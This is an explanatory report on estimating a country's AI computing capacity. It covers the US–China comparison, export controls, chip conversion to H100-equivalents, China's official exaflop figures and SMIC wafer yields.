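# Estimating a country's AI computing capacity and judging when a gap is decisive

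## How AI chips are made and what a national compute estimate counts

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do large amounts of arithmetic quickly, and it is one of the main inputs to building an AI model. Governments and analysts estimate how much of it each country has, partly because it affects which countries can develop the most capable models and partly because the United States has restricted China's access to it since 2022. Most estimates compare those two countries. The practical questions are how much AI training developers in China could do in a year compared with developers in the United States, and how anyone would know.

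Official figures can overstate a country's computing capacity. China's official tally is 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), but it counts a simpler kind of calculation than the Top500 ranking of supercomputers does. On the Top500 standard, the tally would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaflops, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Lists of known data centres, on the other hand, can understate capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who charted such a list from the research institute Epoch AI, treat its Chinese entries as a lower bound because the list covers only verified systems and China's data on its computing infrastructure are opaque.

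Analysts can also estimate a country's compute by counting its chips or by estimating how much computing its AI developers and users need. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and arrived at the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100s, the common unit in such counts. A day later, a colleague's demand-side analysis for ChinaTalk put China's needs at 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague already had Zakaria's number in view and admits that the second method is less precise and involves much more guessing. A chip count can at least be checked at each step against factory capacity, customs records and company accounts.

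### The parts of an accelerator and the firms that make them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a packaged processor with its own memory, built for the arithmetic of AI models. People use the word "chip" for both the whole package and a single piece of silicon inside it, called a die. Counting dies instead of packages can double the total. Nvidia first named its Rubin system after its 144 dies, then renamed it after its 72 packages, according to a study of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI.

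The processor die, or logic die, does the calculating. A factory prints many dies on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put more than one in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. It holds the model's numbers and moves them in and out of the processor, whose arithmetic units sit idle whenever the data arrive too slowly. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares memory to a motorway, with 64 lanes for an ordinary memory module on a circuit board and 2,048 for one HBM4 stack, which moves 40 times as much data. A circuit board's wires are too wide and too far apart to carry that many lanes to a processor, so the memory has to go inside the package, less than a tenth of a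 millimetre from the processor. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine copper wiring that connects them. Advanced packaging joins these parts so that they run as one device, which for Blackwell means fitting eight HBM stacks around the two processor dies.

Few companies do more than one of these jobs. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's supply. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the HBM, the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC for packaging. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest features on a wafer, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes an industry that can grow only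 as fast as its slowest-growing stage of production.

China is building a parallel supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry, now makes most of Huawei's chips, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM. The two chains overlap, however. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. An estimate that counts every Ascend toward China's manufacturing capacity will overstate what China could make if the foreign parts ran out.

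Accelerators are used for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Much of the same hardware can do either, so a count of accelerators alone is not enough to determine how much training a country can do. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, also takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together, and a country may own that many without having them in one place or under one developer.

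### From components to training capacity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) groups accelerator components into three categories: processor dies from advanced factories, memory, and advanced packaging. A finished accelerator needs all three, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Total output is therefore limited by whichever input supports the fewest accelerators.

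The rest of the estimate is bookkeeping. For one country over one year:

$$C = t \cdot u \cdot \Big[\min\big(E,\; S + h\cdot\min(D/d,\; M/m,\; K) + I - X\big) + R\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | effective training capacity, in H100-equivalents running at full rated speed |
| D, d | working processor dies available in the year; dies needed per accelerator |
| M, m | working HBM stacks available in the year; stacks needed per accelerator |
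| K | number of working accelerators that the packaging lines can turn out |
| h | H100-equivalents per finished accelerator |
| S | computing power already installed at the start of the year |
| I | computing power of imported accelerators, smuggled ones included |
| X | computing power of accelerators retired during the year |
| E | the most computing power that the available electricity can run |
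| R | computing power rented in other countries |
| u | utilization, the share of rated throughput that does useful work in a training run |
| t | share of computing power given to training |

All figures for computing power are in H100-equivalents. D and M include components bought abroad, so a count of Huawei's output includes dies made by TSMC. The electricity limit doesn't apply to rented capacity, because another country's grid powers it.

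To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a country has a million working dies and needs two per accelerator, enough for 500,000 accelerators. It has 2.4 million HBM stacks and needs eight per accelerator, enough for 300,000. Its packaging lines can handle 400,000. HBM is therefore the limit, and the country finishes 300,000 accelerators. If each is worth half an H100, that adds 150,000 H100-equivalents. With 500,000 H100-equivalents already installed, 200,000 imported and 50,000 retired, the home total is 800,000, below the 900,000 that the grid can power. Another 200,000 rented abroad brings the total to a million. At 35 percent utilization, with 40 percent of the time going to training, effective training capacity is 140,000 H100-equivalents.

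Doubling this country's supply of dies would not change the final figure. Doubling its supply of HBM would raise the figure by only 5 percent, because packaging would become the constraint at 400,000 accelerators. Moving the training share from 40 to 50 percent would raise it by 25 percent. The two multipliers at the front of the formula can matter more than the factories that public argument tends to focus on, and they are harder to observe from outside. They cancel out of a comparison between two countries only if they are the same in both, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

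A real estimate has to repeat the inner calculation for each type of accelerator. One of Huawei's 2026 models appears to use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so an HBM shortage limits Huawei's other models but not that one. The estimate also has to account for when accelerators arrive, because one delivered in December counts fully toward the year-end total but adds almost nothing to the computing available for training that year.

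### Production and stock

Production is the computing power made in a period, and stock is all the working computing power held at a date. Both are growing fast. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The first estimate covers a longer period, which includes a surge of sales in 2023.

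When sales grow this fast, most of the stock is new. If they rose 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's accelerators would make up 60 percent of all those ever sold, and those more than four years old less than 3 percent, so retirements would hardly affect the total. Retirements should matter more in China. Its share of the world's stock has shrunk, so its own stock has grown more slowly than the world's and contains a larger proportion of old hardware. Accelerators also stop being used for frontier training before they are retired. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between an accelerator's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

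It is easy to get a ratio wrong by confusing annual production with the total stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure compares one year's production at two companies, so it is a poor guide to China's share of the stock. China's stock also includes Nvidia hardware bought in earlier years and chips from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

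### Located, owned and used

The phrase "a country's compute" has three common meanings. If an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a laboratory in Beijing, the compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use.

Published shares of AI compute depend heavily on whether the analyst counts chips by location or by ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) estimates, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled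 accelerators and anything Chinese companies rent abroad. The two figures for China also differ in date and method, so the gap between them does not measure smuggling.

Use is the hardest to observe, but it bears most directly on who can train what. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a count by owner would show two of the leading American developers with almost none. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly cautions that many of the systems in its database are available remotely, and that a machine's location need not determine who runs work on it. Including capacity rented abroad makes a large difference to China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such capacity made up about a fifth of the country's supply in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*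 reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly a quarter.

The formula above measures the capacity a country uses, since it adds R to the capacity within its borders. For the United States, the formula must also subtract the capacity that American data centres rent to foreigners, or the same machines will count towards both countries' totals. Location remains the better measure for some purposes, because a foreign government can pass a rule cutting off access to a rented data centre on its own soil but not to one in Inner Mongolia.

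None of the three meanings implies that a government controls the compute. Liu and Turobov (2026) make this point about the whole AI supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory hosts four. A government's options depend partly on whether its country is home to the company or the site, but it cannot simply direct the activity in either case. National compute totals need the same caution because they add up the machines of competing companies, and customers are already using most of those machines.

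### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Chinese side of the estimate has so many separate terms because of American export controls. Early rules targeted chipmaking tools and particular companies. On October 7, 2022, the United States extended them to all advanced accelerators that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by lowering only the connection speed. It blew tiny electrical fuses on finished A100s, sold them as the A800, and slightly reworked the H100 to make the H800. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that these versions were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. New limits in October 2023 ended the sales, but China had already legally acquired a year's worth of the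 chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s.

Nvidia then offered China a weaker accelerator, the H20. The United States extended its controls to HBM in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks. The Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which froze orders, but in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences. Huawei's access to foreign factories narrowed over the same years. American and Taiwanese rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies, although Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that more than two million Ascend dies reached Huawei through shell companies. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML export an EUV machine to China, as Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* reports.

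By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to ship the stronger H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that loosening the rules on this model could significantly erode the American advantage. The licensing policy required exporters to show that the sales would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. China then effectively blocked the imports to push its companies towards domestic hardware. An estimate that counted the H200s under I because the United States had approved them would have included accelerators that never arrived, or that sat in Hong Kong, where a large number are said to be in storage. Renting abroad remained a partly legal alternative until the United States restricted it in November 2026.

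## Converting different chips into one unit

To add up a country's Nvidia chips, Huawei Ascends and other accelerators, an analyst needs a conversion rate for each model, which is h in the formula above. The usual rate is the accelerator's rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

### The H100-equivalent

One H100-equivalent (H100e) is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the H100's own specification. Analysts convert other accelerators by division, as in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026):

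$$\text{H100e per accelerator} = \frac{\text{rated dense 8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}}$$

No real workload reaches the manufacturer's rating. A "dense" rating assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a rating twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, so anyone who mixes the two will be off by a factor of two.

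The conversion is simple for most chips. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, or 0.66 H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of its 2026 flagship, is rated at about 1,000 trillion, or 0.51 H100e. For Nvidia's B300, the Institute for Progress (IFP) lists an eight-chip server at 36,000 trillion in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which is 4,500 trillion per chip, or 2.27 H100e. The version in Nvidia's larger rack systems is rated at 5,000 trillion, or 2.53 H100e, so the conversion is uncertain by about a tenth if only the chip's name is known.

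The Ascend 910C is harder to convert because it can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Epoch AI instead divides the chip's 16-bit rating by the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second. Wccftech put the 910C at 800 trillion, which gives 0.81 H100e, while ChinaTalk used about 0.77 in its count of China's chips.

The change of format matters more than that small disagreement. It is fair if both chips are doing 16-bit work, but a developer who trains in 8-bit gets 1,979 trillion operations a second from an H100 and still only 800 trillion from a 910C, a ratio of 0.40. The method also ranks the 910C well above its successor, the 950DT, even though the 950DT is faster when each uses its fastest floating-point format. Epoch AI expects 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 to be 910Cs, so rating them at 0.40 would lower its estimate of the company's output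 by nearly a fifth.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. The common floating-point formats, FP16, FP8 and FP4, use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second but makes rounding errors larger. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but the B300's speed triples between FP8 and FP4, from 4,500 trillion to 13,500 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, doesn't support FP4 arithmetic.

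A B300 equals 2.3 H100s if both run FP8, and 6.8 if the B300 switches to FP4 while the H100, which has no FP4 mode, stays at FP8. It equals 4.5 Ascend 950DTs when both run FP8 and 6.75 when both run FP4.

The same choice changes comparisons between countries. IFP estimated how much AI computing power made in 2026 each country would have if the United States exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. The American advantage was 21 times with Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B300) rated at FP8, and 49 times with the same chips rated at FP4. The advantage grows by a factor of 2.3 rather than 3, presumably because the American total also includes Google's and Amazon's chips, which gain nothing from FP4.

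IFP had earlier published a single figure of 31 times, using Total Processing Performance, the measure in American export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores almost the same in FP16 as in FP8, since it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. A B300 scores 36,000 in FP8 and 54,000 in FP4, or 2.3 and 3.4 times the H100's score. IFP warns that the measure can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because it counts FP4 operations whether or not developers can use them.

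In December 2025, AI companies mostly could not use the extra speed of Blackwell's FP4 circuits. IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and most models still used 16-bit formats. Industry experts told IFP that companies were not yet getting faster training from the FP4 circuits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did use 4-bit numbers, but part of its arithmetic needed higher precision, so the work had to run on the FP8 circuits. In the most encouraging result for FP4, Nvidia had used it to train a small model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) without much loss of quality.

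ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later reported that newer models were being trained in FP4, but did not estimate how many. On IFP's assumptions, 21 was the better ratio for training in 2025, and the true ratio moves towards 49 as developers do more of their training in FP4.

### Memory bandwidth

In training, a chip processes many tokens (words or parts of words) at once and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Inference has two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and is also usually limited by arithmetic speed. The second, decode, generates the reply one token at a time and is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move from memory to the processor.

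Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, and runs on one H200. The chip has to read all 100 gigabytes of parameters to produce a token. It reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can produce 48 tokens a second. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 48 tokens a second takes roughly 10 trillion operations a second, or half a percent of the chip's rating.

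A provider can share each reading of the parameters among many users, but it would need about 200 users at once to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Memory often runs out first, because the chip also has to store a record of each conversation. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would halve the data read and double the speed. An H200 can do this too, by storing numbers in 4 bits and calculating with them in 8, so IFP gives Blackwell's FP4 circuits no extra credit for decode.

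A bandwidth-based equivalent divides an accelerator's memory bandwidth by the H100's, which is 3.35 terabytes a second.

| Accelerator | Rated throughput (trillion operations a second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
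| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (16-bit) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor dies and therefore the same H100e, but the 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR. Huawei designed the 950PR, which appears to use ordinary memory, for prefill, where slower memory reduces performance less.

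A million H200s would equal about 440,000 B300s by FP8 arithmetic and 600,000 by memory bandwidth. If the B300s ran in FP4, the first figure would fall below 150,000. A forecast of China's purchases in B300-equivalents therefore needs separate totals for training and inference.

Nvidia's H20 shows how much the choice of conversion rate can matter. It has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but ample bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed. Counting each as one H100, which is defensible for decode, would raise ChinaTalk's total for China by nearly half.

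Huawei's gap with Nvidia is also smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, and found Nvidia ahead by nearly 200 times in arithmetic and 71 times in bandwidth. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which multiply to about 200. Huawei would have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte, so the bandwidth gap is close to the gap in memory supply. Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia's lead of three or four years in chip design gives it less of an advantage in bandwidth because bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. By 2028 it expects the gaps to be about 100 times in arithmetic and 32 times in bandwidth, which are still very large.

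### What both measures leave out

Neither equivalent accounts for how well accelerators work together. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, and the other has 7 million, most of them old or weak. The second country has to split its work among more chips, and chips exchange data more slowly than they read it from their own memory. For example, eight of Nvidia's B200s can read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes a second, but the network between them carries only 14.4.

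ChinaTalk concludes that the second country could not train the next generation of frontier models and that more chips would not help. The penalty is real, but a thought experiment can't measure it. Huawei has worked on this weakness, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 accelerators in one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch AI thinks such engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but it found too little evidence from working systems to assume that the gap disappears. It also expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their rated performance than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature.

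A manufacturer can also choose a comparison that favors its product. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. IFP divided this by 2 for the difference in number format, by 3.5 because the H200s used a slower network than the hardware could support, and by 2.5 for the difference in price, which left Blackwell with an advantage of 1.7 times per dollar. The network adjustment is the most debatable because it assumes larger H200 systems that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Experts told IFP that without those systems, serving a typical large model would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s as on Blackwell.

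Arithmetic throughput in the number format developers actually use is the best single figure for questions about frontier training. Memory bandwidth is usually a better guide to the capacity to serve a finished model, especially when replies are long and decode makes up most of the work.

### China's official exaflop totals

China's official figure of 1,882 exaflops is for its "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of March 2026. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced it at a State Council Information Office press conference on April 21 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The ministry announced 788 exaflops for June 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025) and 2,185 for June 2026 (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026).

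The 1,882 exaflops figure has no stated number format. If it counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.9 million H100s, and if it counts 8-bit operations, it equals 950,000. The 16-bit reading is more likely because Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the 788 exaflops figure as FP16. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, also specified FP16 when it reported 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*.

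China's official total shrinks when converted to the Top500 standard because that ranking counts 64-bit operations. The South China Morning Post's headline claim that China's computing power could be 6,000 times higher than estimates suggest is based on the unadjusted total. It compares that total with China's entries in the Top500, but China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the list.

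The total's scope is less clear than its number format. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines national computing power as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, without specifying a number format. It describes intelligent computing centres as facilities with ordinary processors as well as graphics processors and other specialised chips. A ministry total may therefore include hardware that an accelerator count would leave out.

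Official and industry figures for the same date can differ widely. CAICT, a government research institute, published two national totals for 2023, covering all kinds of computing, in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025). It counted 230 exaflops in data centres and other infrastructure, and 435 from the servers shipped over six years. For the end of 2024, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 exaflops of intelligent computing. The journalist Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put it at 725.

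China could hardly have installed enough chips to go from 90 exaflops to 788 in six months. The ministry probably changed its number format, its coverage or both, and its later figures are much closer to IDC's. It reported 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, but the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

If the March 2026 total is in FP16, it comes to 1.9 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk got by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. This match is not confirmation, because ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips alone runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 million H100e, and the ministry has not said whether its total includes them.

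At the end of 2025, a national platform could assign work to only about 7 percent of China's official computing capacity, or 110 of 1,590 exaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

The official series is more useful for measuring growth, if its definition has stayed the same since mid-2025. Capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026. It rose 146 percent in the year to September, to 2,592 exaflops, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Liu Wenqiang, the research official who gave the September figure, expects inference to make up 85 percent of intelligent computing by 2030. A total based on arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how much of that work China's chips could do.

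## From silicon wafers to working processor dies

The supply of working processor dies, D in the formula for training capacity, is a product of four numbers and the twelve months of the year:

$$D = 12 \cdot W \cdot a \cdot N \cdot Y$$

W is the number of wafers that advanced factories start each month, a is the share of those wafers that carry AI chips, N is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and Y is the yield, the share of dies that work. N can be calculated from the dimensions of the wafer and the die. SMIC does not publish the other three for its advanced lines, and outside estimates can differ by a factor of two or more.

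### Dies per wafer

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the area of a die gives too high a count, because dies that run over the round edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts them:

$$N \approx \frac{\pi w^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi w}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

Here w is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The second term estimates the number of dies lost along the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. The formula leaves out the narrow gaps where the saw cuts, so real counts are a little lower.

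Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The formula gives 106 minus 26, or 80 dies per wafer, which matches the number in a CSIS passage quoted on SemiWiki. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and 143 of those fit on a wafer.

### Yield and die size

A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If fatal defects fall on the wafer independently of one another, the yield follows the Poisson formula:

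$$Y = e^{-\delta A}$$

where δ is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI works through an example based on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. That implies a δ of 0.26. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work.

The table extends this example to Huawei's accelerators. Its figures are calculated, not taken from SMIC's production records. Each row uses a different yield model, with δ set so that 70 percent of the phone dies work.

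| Yield model | Formula | Yield, 665 mm² die | Yield, 400 mm² die | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | $e^{-\delta A}$ | 18% | 35% | 7 | 25 |
| Murphy | $\left(\frac{1-e^{-\delta A}}{\delta A}\right)^2$ | 22% | 38% | 9 | 27 |
| Negative binomial, clustering parameter 2 | $\left(1+\frac{\delta A}{2}\right)^{-2}$ | 26% | 41% | 11 | 29 |
| Seeds | $\frac{1}{1+\delta A}$ | 32% | 44% | 13 | 32 |

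The models assume different amounts of defect clustering. A scratch can ruin several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so for the same number of defects, clustering leaves more dies intact. The Poisson model assumes no clustering, and the Seeds model assumes the most. The choice of model affects the estimate more for large dies, and nearly doubles it for the 910C.

In every row, a wafer makes at least 2.4 times as many 950s as 910Cs. The gain comes partly from using less silicon in each accelerator and partly from dividing that silicon into smaller dies. Under the Poisson model, a wafer would make about 8 accelerators instead of 25 if Huawei put the 950's 800 mm² into a single die. With two dies, a defect wastes 400 mm² of silicon, because the factory can discard the bad die and keep its neighbour. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei moved to smaller dies.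 The gain in computing power is smaller, about 2.2 times, because each 950 has a lower H100e rating than a 910C.

The comparison assumes the same defect density for both accelerators, which favours the 950. SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3, a newer and more difficult process than the N+2 process used for the Kirin 9020. Still, under the Poisson model, a wafer would yield more 950s than 910Cs until N+3's defect density reached about 0.58 per square centimetre, more than twice the assumed value.

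### Reading a reported yield

The CSIS passage puts the yield for Huawei's accelerator dies at about 20 percent, or 16 of the 80 on a wafer. For a 665 mm² die, that implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, close to the 0.26 in Epoch AI's phone example. Reports of a 70 percent yield and a 20 percent yield at SMIC could therefore both be true of the same production line, if the first is for phone chips and the second for accelerators.

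The 20 percent figure includes only dies with no defects that hurt performance. An unknown share of the others run with degraded performance, but according to the passage, there is little demand for Huawei's degraded chips, unlike Nvidia's. Nvidia designs its chips to tolerate some defects. The H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the standard server version uses only 132, so a die with a few broken blocks can still pass. Accepting dies with defects raises the yield without any improvement in manufacturing.

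Many published yield figures come without the die size or the test used. *China Bolsters Support for Domestic AI Chipmakers* puts SMIC at about 20 percent and TSMC at 80 to 90 percent, apparently for chips designed by Cambricon. index.vn gives SMIC 25 to 46 percent at 7nm and about 20 percent at 5nm, against as much as 90 percent for its competitors. If the 46 percent is right and refers to a 665 mm² die, the same process would make about 90 working dies per wafer for the 950, compared with about 15 if it refers to a phone die.

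TSMC's 90 percent yield has the same problem. Reaching it with 665 mm² dies would require about a sixteenth of the defect density in the phone example, so the figure more plausibly describes smaller dies or a test that accepts partly defective ones. The ratio of TSMC's 90 percent to SMIC's 20 percent does not measure how their yields would compare on the same chip.

Chips can be produced despite low yields. In March 2026, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 would not be viable for data centre AI chips, because their dies are much larger than those in phones. But Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was already in mass production that quarter. By May, TechInsights was describing smaller dies and advanced packaging in *The $100 Billion Question* as a way to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

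### SMIC's capacity

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls the estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7nm and 5nm capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting capacity of about 20,000.

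Year-end capacity also overstates that year's output. If SMIC expanded steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month over 2026, it could start an average of only 52,500 a month. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so many accelerators finished in 2026 began as wafers in 2025.

Even the lower estimate, 20,000 wafers a month, would probably cover Huawei's needs for 2026. Epoch AI forecasts 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s. At 7 and 25 per wafer, respectively, these would take about 8,600 wafers a month if SMIC made every die, before any packaging losses. That is 43 percent of the lower estimate, or 14 percent of a capacity of 60,000. Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production and that memory would be the tighter limit.

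They wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That must be a mistake, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies the size of the 910C's, including defective ones. Tom's Hardware gives the estimate as several million chips a year, which is much closer to what the yield calculation allows.

Analysts can also estimate capacity from the machines that print the wafers. Without EUV, SMIC relies on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, an older kind of lithography machine. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, that Chinese chipmakers had imported 343 of these scanners by early 2026, including about 270 of one ASML model that can make 7nm-class chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* adds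 the centre's estimate that one such scanner, in a factory with enough other equipment, could support more than 100,000 910C-equivalents a year.

Multiplying the two numbers gives 27 million accelerators a year, far more than any estimate of China's production. Some of the scanners belong to memory makers, others print older kinds of chips, and it is unclear how many are running. The scanner count is more useful for judging how far China could convert existing factories than for estimating current output.

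### Other users and other factories

The share of wafers that goes to AI chips is a business decision, and it can change faster than a factory can expand. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that Ascends took a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors made better business sense. At a 70 percent yield, a wafer produces about 320 of Huawei's Kirin phone processors. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and making 40 million Kirins would take about 10,000 wafers a month, more than it would need for all the accelerators Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Huawei could give up some of that production without leaving China short of phones, because Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy processors made by TSMC.

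Other chip designers want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than design capability. This is consistent with the finding that Huawei has enough, because a foundry can have room for its largest customer's accelerators and still be unable to serve everyone else. For a national estimate, *a* has to include wafers for Cambricon and other designers as well as Huawei.

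SMIC's results are a weak guide to how full its 7nm lines are. The company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. But that figure covers all of SMIC's factories, and the company's co-chief executive attributed most of the surge in demand to supporting parts such as power-management chips.

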